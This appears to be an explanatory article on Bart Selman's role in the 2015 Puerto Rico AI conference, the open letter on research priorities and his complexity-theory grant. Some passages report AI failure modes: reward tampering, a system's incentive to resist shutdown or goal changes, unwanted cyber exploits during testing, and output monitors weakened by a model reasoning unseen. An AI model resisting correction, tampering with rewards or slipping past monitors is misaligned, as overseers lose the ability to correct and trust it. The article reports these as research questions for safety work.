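# Bart Selman, the 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference and the research priorities letter

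## The January 2015 conference and Selman's talk there

Bart Selman is a professor of computer science at Cornell University. He works on automated reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs draw conclusions from facts and rules in a formal language. He received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1991 and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories before moving to Cornell. In January 2015 he helped organise a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and spoke there in a session on the "intelligence explosion". He was also among the first to sign the open letter that resulted from the conference.

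The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted the Puerto Rico conference, its first. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others founded the non-profit in 2014. It aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks.

Selman had already chaired a panel on the long-term effects of AI with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned it in 2008. AAAI asked the panel's 25 members to respond, among other things, to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. One source of these fears was the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, and these design still better ones, until they are far past human ability.

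The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But the members also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Some wanted a better definition of the intelligence explosion.

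### The meeting in San Juan

The conference ran from Friday 2 to Monday 5 January 2015. Its goal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to identify research that could help to maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls, and to bring the people who build AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers admitted no press and promised that nobody's talks or statements would be shared outside the conference without that person's permission. They called this the Chatham House Rule, although the usual rule is looser and lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. Most speakers, including Selman, later agreed to publish their slides.

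Eleven people sat on the scientific organising committee. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought a year earlier. Peter Norvig was director of research at Google, and he and Stuart Russell of Berkeley had written the field's standard textbook. The others were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Francesca Rossi, Murray Shanahan, Tegmark, Horvitz and Selman. The organisers introduced Horvitz and Selman as the co-chairs of the AAAI panel. This probably helped reassure researchers who would have stayed away from a meeting of futurists.

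The guests still came from a range of fields. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, lists about 75 people, including machine-learning researchers, philosophers, investors, Google's general counsel and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale who attended, later criticised the choice of guests.

The programme had four themes: the economic impact of AI, the prospects for building human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Saturday morning opened with one review talk on each theme. Each theme then had a three-hour session, with short talks by a few speakers followed by a panel discussion. There were long breaks on the beach between sessions.

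Selman spoke on Sunday afternoon in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The other speakers were Tallinn; Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had published *Superintelligence* the year before; and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, who later that month gave money for research of the kind the meeting recommended. Legg, Shanahan, Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined them for the discussion. Yudkowsky was from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that had long warned about superintelligence. The organisers asked what the likely outcomes would be if an intelligence explosion happened, and what people could do now to make a good outcome more probable. They also asked whether containment would be a problem and whether "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, was feasible.

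### What had changed since 2009

Selman's file has eight slides, including a title page. They show the outline of his talk but not its wording, and the discussion that followed stayed private.

Selman began by recalling, in *Intelligence Explosion*, that the AAAI panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and that its members had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he said, the sentiment had changed "among a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. By contrast, he and Horvitz had written in the 2009 interim report that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing".

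Selman cited no survey on the slide, so it is hard to tell how large the "good fraction" was. Comparing the two meetings does not settle it, since only five of the panel's 25 members appear among the Puerto Rico biographies: Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman himself. The people in San Juan had also accepted an invitation to discuss this subject. The slide records the view of one well-placed observer, who had chaired the sceptical panel and no longer shared its calm. He made the same point to a reporter that month for Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015). He named computer vision and speech recognition as things that were starting to work, and added that "that's making it more urgent to look at this issue".

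Perception was the main cause on his list. For fifty years, he argued, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search, planning and decision-making on the assumption that the program would be given a description of the world. Nobody could supply that description automatically, because robots could not really see or hear. He said that Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford built in 2005, drove around "blind", presumably meaning that it had sensors but could not recognise what was around it. Once a machine can turn images and sound into a usable description, all the older methods can use it. Selman connected this with the symbol-grounding problem, an old puzzle about how a symbol inside a program, such as the word "cup", comes to refer to cups.

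Selman illustrated the gain with RoboBrain, a project by Ashutosh Saxena and colleagues to build a large store of knowledge that many robots could share. The aim was a robot that could help in a house. It would learn from video to recognise what people were doing, anticipate what they would do next, and use existing planning methods to put together sequences of hundreds of actions. As a specialist in planning and reasoning, Selman welcomed this because his field's tools would at last be used outside the laboratory.

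Selman's next slide listed further causes, starting with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He took its success as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis" that the main obstacle to intelligent machines was a lack of computing power. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but delivered little for two decades. They began to work when computing power and data had grown by several orders of magnitude.

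That history only partly supports Moravec. Selman listed data alongside computing power, and data is not hardware, so it is safer to conclude that scale had been the bottleneck. He also noted in an aside on the slide that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The aside is important because if the experts of 2009 did not foresee the most important development of the next five years, their lack of concern about the following decades deserved less weight than it had seemed to. The same failure of foresight counts against confident forecasts in the other direction, including Selman's own.

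The remaining causes were more practical. Many people online were supplying data from which machines could learn how humans divide up and describe the world. Companies had begun to put whole engineering teams on a single system, as IBM had done with Watson, its question-answering program. Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale that Selman said was unprecedented in the field.

### The "game changer" and the Styrofoam table

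Selman hypothesized from these causes that combining existing techniques (perception, deep learning, inference and planning) would be "a game changer for AI systems". He did not say on the slides how soon this would happen or what the change would be.

As a forecast of AI's capabilities, this has held up well. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, describes systems that carry out difficult, open-ended tasks, use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. Selman's wording suggests that engineers would build such systems by connecting a perception program to separate planning and reasoning programs. In the systems of 2026, a single large neural network has instead learned much of the reasoning and planning from data, and older techniques play a supporting part.

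Selman said two important unknowns were whether machines could understand the deeper meaning of natural language and whether they could acquire common sense. He gave one example, which he credited to Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a former member of the AAAI panel: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." To understand the sentence, a machine must be able to tell whether "it" refers to the ball or the table.

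Grammar alone doesn't show whether "it" means the ball or the table. Readers can tell that it means the table because they know that Styrofoam is light and weak, that a heavy ball would go through a Styrofoam table, and that a Styrofoam ball would bounce off an ordinary one. If "steel" replaces "Styrofoam", "it" means the ball, although the rest of the sentence stays the same. A program that relies on word order, or on a rule such as "choose the nearest noun", must therefore get one of the two sentences wrong.

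Hector Levesque, who had supervised Selman's doctorate, turned such twin sentences into a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Levesque proposed it in 2011 and that several systems scored above 90% by 2019. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance (about 50%) on the original 285 examples reached 57.1% in 2018. A year later, a language model called RoBERTa, given extra training on similar problems, reached 90.1%, about as good as a person. Selman's example therefore still illustrated an unsolved problem three years after his talk, but no longer did a year later.

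Solving the challenge did not necessarily mean that the machines had acquired common sense. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) states that researchers solved it by fine-tuning networks on additional data, "without particular advancements in commonsense reasoning being made". WinoGrande, a larger successor with about 44,000 problems, also proved easier for language models than its makers had expected. The criticism is fair for the systems of 2019, which had been trained for the test. It has much less force against current models, which handle sentences like Etzioni's in the course of work that was not designed to test pronouns. Selman had reason to list common sense as an unknown in 2015, but in 2026 his example no longer shows a limit of the technology.

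In San Juan, Selman said that more researchers now saw "human-level AI and beyond" as approaching, and he discussed what they should do about it. He did not answer the question in the session's title. On his slides, he did not describe how a system might improve itself or estimate how far such improvement could go. He worked on that question later, with a grant from FLI.

### Safeguards in place of containment

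He wrote that there was no consensus here. The obvious model was the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Selman had used the comparison before. In 2009 he and Horvitz picked Asilomar for their own panel, partly for its symbolism but mainly, they admitted, because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. They insisted that the two meetings were alike only in the scientists' sense of responsibility. The biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on their research, whereas AI was a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

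By 2015 Selman no longer believed in graceful progress, so he replaced that difference with two others. First, the experiments of 1975 carried immediate risks for the researchers and the population, which gave everyone a reason to agree. Second, scientists could agree on a remedy that dealt with much of the risk, which was to contain the experiments physically in laboratories and forgo the most dangerous ones.

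Biologists could confine a dangerous organism to a laboratory, but AI researchers could not confine general methods that companies were already selling. Selman thought that researchers could reach consensus on banning one particular use of AI, autonomous lethal drones. Restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder. Face recognition can help a weapon find its target, but in 2015 it already existed and had many other uses. Self-driving cars and automated trading need the same methods that let a machine act without a human operator. Wired observed that the biologists' 1975 meeting had "a much more concrete result" than the one in Puerto Rico.

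The argument about general-purpose techniques is as strong now as it was then, but the claim that AI experiments pose no immediate danger has weakened. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies the inner workings of its models, mentions unwanted behaviour by AI systems that included cyber exploits against real people and systems. One such incident occurred during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute. Such an experiment can do immediate harm outside the laboratory, and cutting the system off from the internet is much like the containment of 1975. However, this protects outsiders only during the test, not once the system is in general use.

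Selman himself proposed that the field agree to build safeguards into AI systems to keep their behaviour within acceptable boundaries. He called this "a more promising direction" and linked it with Russell's idea of AI that is friendly by design. Although he did not spell this out on the slide, a field with strong commercial interests is more likely to agree on safeguards than on banning a technique, because companies can keep their product and make it safer instead of giving up something useful. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on the safeguards working, and Selman presented both of his examples as research problems.

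The first was a provable constraint on what a system can do. In formal verification, engineers describe a system and a forbidden outcome in logic, then have a program search for any case in which the system produces that outcome. If the program can show that no such case exists, the constraint holds. The search is a problem in automated reasoning, which is close to Selman's own field. The AAAI panel had wanted the same thing in 2009, when its members were still sceptical about the danger. Selman had since come to see the problem as more urgent, but his view of the remedy had changed much less.

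Selman noted in brackets that it is difficult to verify the system itself and to describe new or unpredictable environments. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) explain the second difficulty in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the longer paper that accompanied the open letter. Engineers judge ordinary software against a fixed, known model of the machine that runs it. A robot or self-driving car operates in surroundings that its designer only partly knows, so a proof about its behaviour is only as good as the assumptions about those surroundings. Russell and his colleagues suggest proving the more modest claim that the system acts correctly given what it knows. Systems that learn are harder still, because the mathematical guarantees available for them mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and even there require enormous amounts of data.

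His second example was a separate AI module to "watch" over a running system. The module has to detect problems as they arise, early enough for someone or something to intervene, but this doesn't require a proof covering every possible situation. The module can also make mistakes.

This part of the talk is closest to present practice. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, because many of the techniques are new and researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and what their limits are. Simpler monitors, which read only a model's outputs and written reasoning, may even become less effective as models improve. Anthropic found that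 Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves such monitors with less to read.

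## The open letter and its research priorities

FLI circulated an open letter among the guests in San Juan and published it on Sunday 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended. A guest from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) later included it in a list of things he had signed, describing it as a letter circulated at the meeting. FLI's announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), is dated 11 January, as is *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks. Some accounts give 12 January, probably because much of the press reported the letter that Monday.

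The four-paragraph letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter*, begins by saying that for about twenty years AI researchers had mainly been building agents, or systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. The signatories credit shared theory, data and computing power for recent successes in tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation. They argue that once such a technology leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, so companies invest more. AI will therefore probably affect society more and more, they write, and the benefits might include an end to disease and poverty. They say researchers should study how to obtain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

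In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and state that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They name the AAAI panel as a forerunner and say that the work will need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. In the last paragraph, they say that the research is timely and that people can begin parts of it now.

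The letter does not call for a slowdown, pause, ban or regulation, although FLI called for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. It does not mention superintelligence or describe any of the pitfalls. Researchers had very little to lose by signing it, and people who disagreed about nearly everything else in the debate could do so.

### Who signed it and who wrote it

CSER counted over 70 signatories at the release. A day later, the news agency AFP reported hundreds in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). The later totals seem to contradict one another. In August, Ju (2015) reported nearly 10,000 in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, an article for Cornell's news service, but AAAI's *AI Magazine* gave nearly 7,000 in an issue that appeared on 31 December. FLI's page for the letter gives over 8,000 in the text and 11,251 at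 the top.

The figures are consistent if the magazine's editors, who wrote that they had counted "by press time", finished their page well before August. FLI presumably stopped updating the sentence about 8,000 people while its counter kept running, which makes 11,251 the most recent total. The same page gives its publication date as 28 October 2015, nine months after reporters quoted the letter. FLI's page about the January conference is also dated October 2015, so FLI probably moved old material to a new website that month.

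Selman was the fourth person to sign the letter. *AI Magazine* listed the earliest signatories in order, beginning with Russell, Dietterich (then president of AAAI), Horvitz and Selman. His place on the list shows how early he gave his support, but not whether he wrote any of the text. The suggested citation on the magazine's website names ten people, including Selman, as the letter's authors, but they are just the first ten signatories. The citation ends with Scott Phoenix of the start-up Vicarious and omits Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who signed eleventh.

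Russell was probably the letter's main author. According to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), he drafted the letter and signed it first. The BBC credited the letter to FLI, which is compatible with this, since Tegmark was the institute's president and worked with Russell on the priorities document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that the letter was based on their document, and most of the letter matches the document's opening section almost word for word. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) also names these three as the document's drafters. In the version of 23 January 2015, they credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with major input and thank seventeen other people by name, including Selman, for "valuable feedback".

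Selman has a larger part in two other accounts. Ju wrote that Selman and Carla Gomes, a fellow computer scientist at Cornell, "helped write" the letter. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which draws on an interview with Selman, describes him as a contributor to both the letter and the document. Neither account specifies what he contributed. Universities also tend to describe their own staff generously. The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) credited the law professor Ryan Calo, another of the seventeen, with "substantial input" to the document. Selman most likely commented on drafts that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had written. The evidence for Gomes is weaker, because she appears neither in the acknowledgements nor among the earliest signatories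 that the magazine printed.

### Verification, validity, security and control

The letter refers readers to the priorities document, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, for specific research questions. Some of the short-term questions belong to economics and law, such as which jobs machines will take over first, or whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The document groups the research for computer scientists by four ways an AI system can go wrong.

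Verification, the kind of proof Selman had discussed in his talk, is concerned with the question "Did I build the system right?" The document's best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. Russell and his colleagues hoped that engineers could do the same for AI by proving properties of each component and combining the proofs. This approach suits a system made of separate modules for perceiving, predicting and choosing much better than it suits the single large networks of 2026.

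A system can be proved to meet its requirements and still do harm. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". It is useless in practice if φ is false in the real world, and misleading if ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and his colleagues call this problem validity and summarise it as "Did I build the right system?" Their example comes from the textbook that Russell wrote with Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its container is given the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up. The designer should have made a clean floor the goal. A proof cannot catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

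Selman gave Popular Science much the same reason for supporting the research. He said that people often give AI systems "fairly high level goals", and that it is reasonable to study how to stop a system from reaching its goal in a way nobody anticipated.

Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating a system. The document mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private data from web servers' memory. Better-verified software could prevent many such flaws, but not all, because a proof of security rests on assumptions. Russell and his colleagues also thought attackers would probably use AI themselves, and attackers have since done so.

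Control applies when the other precautions have failed, and its question is "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The example is working out when a self-driving car should hand the wheel back to a person and how that person can take over safely. More generally, people have limited attention, so designers need to decide which of a machine's choices are important enough to put before a human.

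### If machines surpass people

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then consider AI that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. They don't predict that it will arrive, but they argue that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, given how badly experts have done with such predictions. In 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called nuclear energy "moonshine". The three also argue that even a small chance justifies modest spending, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. The comparison is imperfect, because an insurer pays if the house burns down, but research may not produce a working safeguard. The argument is a good reason to spend some money on the question, but it doesn't show which research to fund.

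This part covers harder problems under the same four headings. Under verification, the new problem is a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Ideally, the system would prove before each change that its successor will reason reliably. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program therefore cannot prove in the obvious way that a successor that reasons as it does is reliable. Russell and his colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

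Under validity, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses what researchers now call value alignment, which means designing AI systems so that their goals and actions accord with human values. Writing those values down is not practical for a machine that acts in many areas of life. Even translating the law literally into a numerical goal was far out of reach in 2015, and it would have worked badly because legislators assume that people will apply the law flexibly. A very capable system trained by reward might tamper with its reward signal instead of doing the task. One alternative in the document is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do.

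The long-term problem of control starts from the observation that a machine with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task afterwards. It has a similar reason to resist changes to its goals. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist such corrections, and Russell and his colleagues thought that theoretical and practical work on corrigibility looked feasible.

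At the end of this part, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses the intelligence explosion and quotes the sceptical report that Horvitz and Selman wrote for the AAAI panel in 2009. The quotation is the clearest trace of Selman in the document, although he had just told the conference that the mood it records was out of date. It still supports the case for research, because it shows that even sceptics had wanted the subject studied. It is followed by a passage from Horvitz's plan for a long-running study of AI at Stanford, on whether people could one day lose control of superintelligent systems.

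Some of the document's proposals also resemble the safeguards Selman proposed in San Juan. He wanted provable constraints on a system's behaviour, and the document includes research that might show rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. He also suggested separate AI modules to monitor a running system. As the nearest equivalent, Russell and his colleagues recommend anomaly-detection software as part of a "container" for AI that might misbehave. They were more hopeful about containment than Selman, who had treated it as an advantage biologists had over AI researchers. It is impossible to tell who influenced whom, because the drafters used suggestions from the guests and the ideas were common in the field.

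### The headlines and the common ground

Statt's CNET report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". The headline of the BBC's report, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was nearly the reverse of the truth, since the signatories had asked for more research and pledged nothing. The article itself was more accurate, but it ended with Stephen Hawking's warning, from a month earlier, that AI could end the human race. Hawking had signed the letter, but it did not include that warning. In *Rise of the Machines* (2015), the computer scientist Michael Littman complained of "harrowing headlines".

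Selman tried to correct this impression that week, explaining that the letter was meant to get AI researchers and developers to pay more attention to safety, and to inform policymakers and the public without alarming them. He had discussed such fears publicly on 4 July 2014, six months before the letter, as a guest on Olney's radio programme about Hawking's warnings, *Artificial intelligence on the Loose!* (2014).

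He was blunter with Popular Science, saying that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should work on the intelligence explosion, starting by defining the problem, and compared them to physicists who calculate the effects of some cosmic catastrophe. He also thought newcomers underestimated how quickly problems grow as they scale up, a point he later pursued with a grant from FLI. He expected computers to reach human level in some abilities within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure that they would become great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected that there might be fundamental barriers, but the AI systems of 2026 have made that doubt outdated.

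These remarks sound calmer than Selman's talk, which stressed how fast the field was accelerating. The two are consistent if his urgency was about making ordinary systems behave as intended, not about superintelligence. But "us" did not cover everyone behind the letter, so his account is a better guide to his own reasons for signing than to FLI's. On 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended. He spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science then added a note admitting that its article had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

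Other signatories had their own reasons. Oren Etzioni, who signed fifteenth, believed that one-sided coverage of the supposed dangers was maligning the field. Toby Walsh, another early signatory, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (2015) that AI capable of threatening society was probably still some way off, and that climate change needed attention sooner. Yudkowsky, at the other extreme, also signed. Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people like these. Its mild wording made that possible, but also makes the thousands of signatures weak evidence of how many researchers feared superintelligence.

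People argued about the letter's meaning all year. In April, Horvitz said that journalists had exaggerated his differences with Bill Gates over AI, as Galef (2015) reported in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*. In December, the head of a Washington think tank called supporters of the research the letter proposed Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that they wanted to keep AI research going by making sure it stayed beneficial. They feared that accidents would otherwise damage public confidence and slow the field. When the priorities document appeared in *AI Magazine* that winter, its conclusion included a sentence, absent from the January version, rejecting the label "anti-AI".

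By August, Selman was drawing attention to AI's economic effect, which he told Ju was a nearer-term problem that researchers had perhaps not analysed enough. He said that household robots might be some way off, but cloud computing and automatic translation were already changing society, and technology was arguably already destroying more jobs than it created. Ju's article gives no figures to support this claim about jobs. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were more cautious in the document on which Selman had commented, writing that people disagreed about AI's exact effect on the economy and about how to separate it from the effect of other information technology.

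## The grant to study superhuman AI with complexity theory, 2015 to 2018

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used Musk's $10 million to start a grants programme. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, added roughly $1 million, judging by the total in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015). That summer FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. According to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, it awarded $6.5 million in this first round.

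Selman's share was $24,950, about 0.4% of the total. Nick Bostrom's planned research centre at Oxford was to receive sixty times as much. Selman led the project with Carla Gomes. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who was moving from Stanford to MIT, later presented it with them.

In his proposal, Selman wrote of a "general consensus" among AI researchers that progress was accelerating and that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. In the technical version, he limited this to "a range of cognitive tasks". He asked whether progress would speed up further after that and, if so, how soon machines would become superhuman, a question he had left open in San Juan. He planned to answer it with complexity theory, which computer scientists had developed since the 1970s to study how much time and memory different problems require.

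FLI's page about the project, *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016), lists workshops but no publications. Selman also took part in a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley in 2016 on robust and beneficial AI. The ideas behind the project are easiest to follow in a short set of slides from 2017 and an interview from 2018.

### Problems that outgrow computers

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability (SAT). The task is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its variables. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible choices, so if a program tries them all, running it on a computer a thousand times faster lets it handle only about ten more variables in the same time. If most thinking were like this, a machine that kept making itself faster would soon gain very little, and an intelligence explosion would stall.

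Gomes told Ju that chess is "a baby problem" because it has a small board and a few pieces, whereas a real road system has thousands of self-driving cars and people.

Theorists sort problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the input. Growth is "polynomial" if it follows a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube, and "exponential" if it is like the doubling in SAT. Selman, Gomes and Williams, in *Scaling-up AI Systems*, their 2017 slides, arranged familiar tasks from easy to hard:

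| Class | What a computer can do with problems in the class | Examples on the slides |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solve them in polynomial time | Sorting, databases, shortest path |
| NP | Check a proposed solution in polynomial time | SAT, scheduling, deep learning |
| PSPACE | Solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Planning, chess with a limited number of moves |
| EXP | Solve them in exponential time | Games like Go |

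Each class contains all the classes above it in the table. The examples given for NP, PSPACE and EXP are "complete", meaning they are among the hardest problems in their class. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

By 2017 Selman and the other two researchers assumed that machines were moving up to harder classes of problems, and asked instead whether people would still be able to understand the machines. They did not estimate when AI would become superhuman or how fast it would improve. The new question was more useful for safety, since people can hardly supervise decisions they cannot follow, but it left the grant proposal's question unanswered.

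They hypothesized, optimistically, that people can often understand a computation over millions of variables through the behaviour of a few dozen key ones. The machine could identify these variables and in that sense explain the computation.

### Backdoor variables

The key variables come from a much earlier paper. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) introduced them in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* to explain a puzzle. SAT is very hard in the worst case, yet programs were solving practical problems with up to a million variables and five million constraints. (The term has nothing to do with the secret entrances to computer systems that security researchers also call backdoors.)

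A backdoor is defined relative to a sub-solver, a fast, simple procedure that may give up on a formula but is correct whenever it answers. A set of variables is a backdoor if some choice of values for them lets the sub-solver find a solution to the rest. It is a strong backdoor if, for every choice of values, the sub-solver either finds a solution or shows that there is none. One good choice is enough to prove that a formula has a solution, but proving that it has none takes a strong backdoor because every choice must be ruled out.

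A small formula makes this clearer:

(x or a) and (not a or b) and (x or not b) and (not x or c) and (not c or d) and (not x or not d)

The formula has five variables and so 32 possible assignments. If x is false, the first bracket makes a true and the second makes b true, but the third requires b to be false. If x is true, the fourth bracket makes c true and the fifth makes d true, but the sixth requires d to be false. Neither case works, so the formula has no solution. The variable x is a strong backdoor on its own, so only two cases need checking instead of 32. This formula would be easy to solve anyway, because each bracket contains only two terms and there are fast methods for all such formulas.

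The savings are enormous in larger problems. Thirty key variables give about a billion cases, which a computer can work through, but a million variables give 2 to the millionth power, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

Williams and his colleagues looked for backdoors in five formulas from practical and mathematical problems. In one about planning deliveries, 12 of the 6,783 variables formed a backdoor, and the largest backdoor they reported had 53 of 8,704 variables. They acknowledged that finding a small backdoor is generally hard, but proved that if the backdoor is small enough, finding and using it still takes less time than trying every assignment.

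All five formulas had solutions. The researchers were still adapting their program to formulas without solutions, so they had not yet shown that small strong backdoors are common in practice. Random formulas usually lack small backdoors, which suggests that the approach depends on regularities in practical problems. Others have since extended the idea. Most recently, *Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2026) applied it to a harder relative of SAT, which Selman placed in PSPACE in his slides.

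### The Erdős discrepancy problem

For a concrete test, Selman and his co-authors chose a problem about endless sequences of plus ones and minus ones. The problem concerns sums of evenly spaced terms, such as the third, sixth, ninth and so on, stopping at any point. In the 1930s the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no sequence keeps all such sums, for every spacing, within a fixed bound, however large.

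For a bound of 1, the proof takes a few lines. If the first term is +1, the second must be −1, or the two would add up to 2. The fourth must be +1 to balance the second, and the third must be −1 to make the first four add up to zero. *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (Konev and Lisitsa, 2014) continues like this up to the twelfth term. By then the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth terms add up to −2, which breaks the bound. The same argument works with the signs reversed, so no sequence of twelve terms stays within 1.

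A bound of 2 is far harder. In 2010 Polymath, an online collaboration of mathematicians, found sequences of 1,124 terms by computer and thought it unlikely that a clever search could settle the question. Konev and Lisitsa settled it in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014) by translating it into SAT. One program took about 800 seconds to find a sequence of 1,160 terms that stays within 2, and another took about six hours to prove that no sequence of 1,161 terms does.

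A patient reader can check the sequence of 1,160 terms, but the proof about 1,161 is too long for anyone to read. Selman and his co-authors gave its size as 8 GB, which matches none of the published figures. Konev and Lisitsa's first version was about 13 GB, roughly the size of Wikipedia. They reduced it to 1.67 GB with a more compact translation into logic, and to 850 MB by removing information that only speeds up the checking. They still thought a mathematician was unlikely to verify half a billion lines by hand. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) describes two later proofs of this type, one of 200 terabytes and another of two petabytes.

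Selman and his co-authors asked whether a version that people can follow exists, and thought that it probably does. They also described the Erdős discrepancy conjecture as "solved 2014", although Konev and Lisitsa had settled only the bound of 2. Selman knew the difference, because he, Le Bras and Gomes had proved the case of a bound of 3 for a special type of sequence in *On the Erdős Discrepancy Problem* (2014). In this type of sequence, the sixth term, for example, is the second multiplied by the third. The longest such sequence that stays within the bound has 127,645 terms.

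Terence Tao proved the full conjecture in September 2015, more than a year before the slides. In *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, Tao (2015) used a Polymath group result to reduce the problem to randomly chosen sequences of the same special type. He then showed that any such sequence that might keep the sums small must closely resemble a well-understood kind of function from number theory, and that the sums grow without limit in that case too.

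Tao's proof answers Selman's question only in part. Specialists can read it, and it implies that no infinite sequence can stay within 2. But it is not a translation of the machine's proof, and it does not explain why such sequences stop at 1,160 terms. In *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions* (2015), the mathematician Timothy Gowers had found it hard to imagine an argument that proved the general conjecture without also "proving" the false claim that every sequence of 1,000 terms breaks the bound of 2. Tao's argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns infinite sequences. Konev and Lisitsa had looked for a simpler core in their own proof and found that they needed only steps up to 358, out of a possible 387, a reduction too small to make the proof readable.

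### Typical cases and explanations

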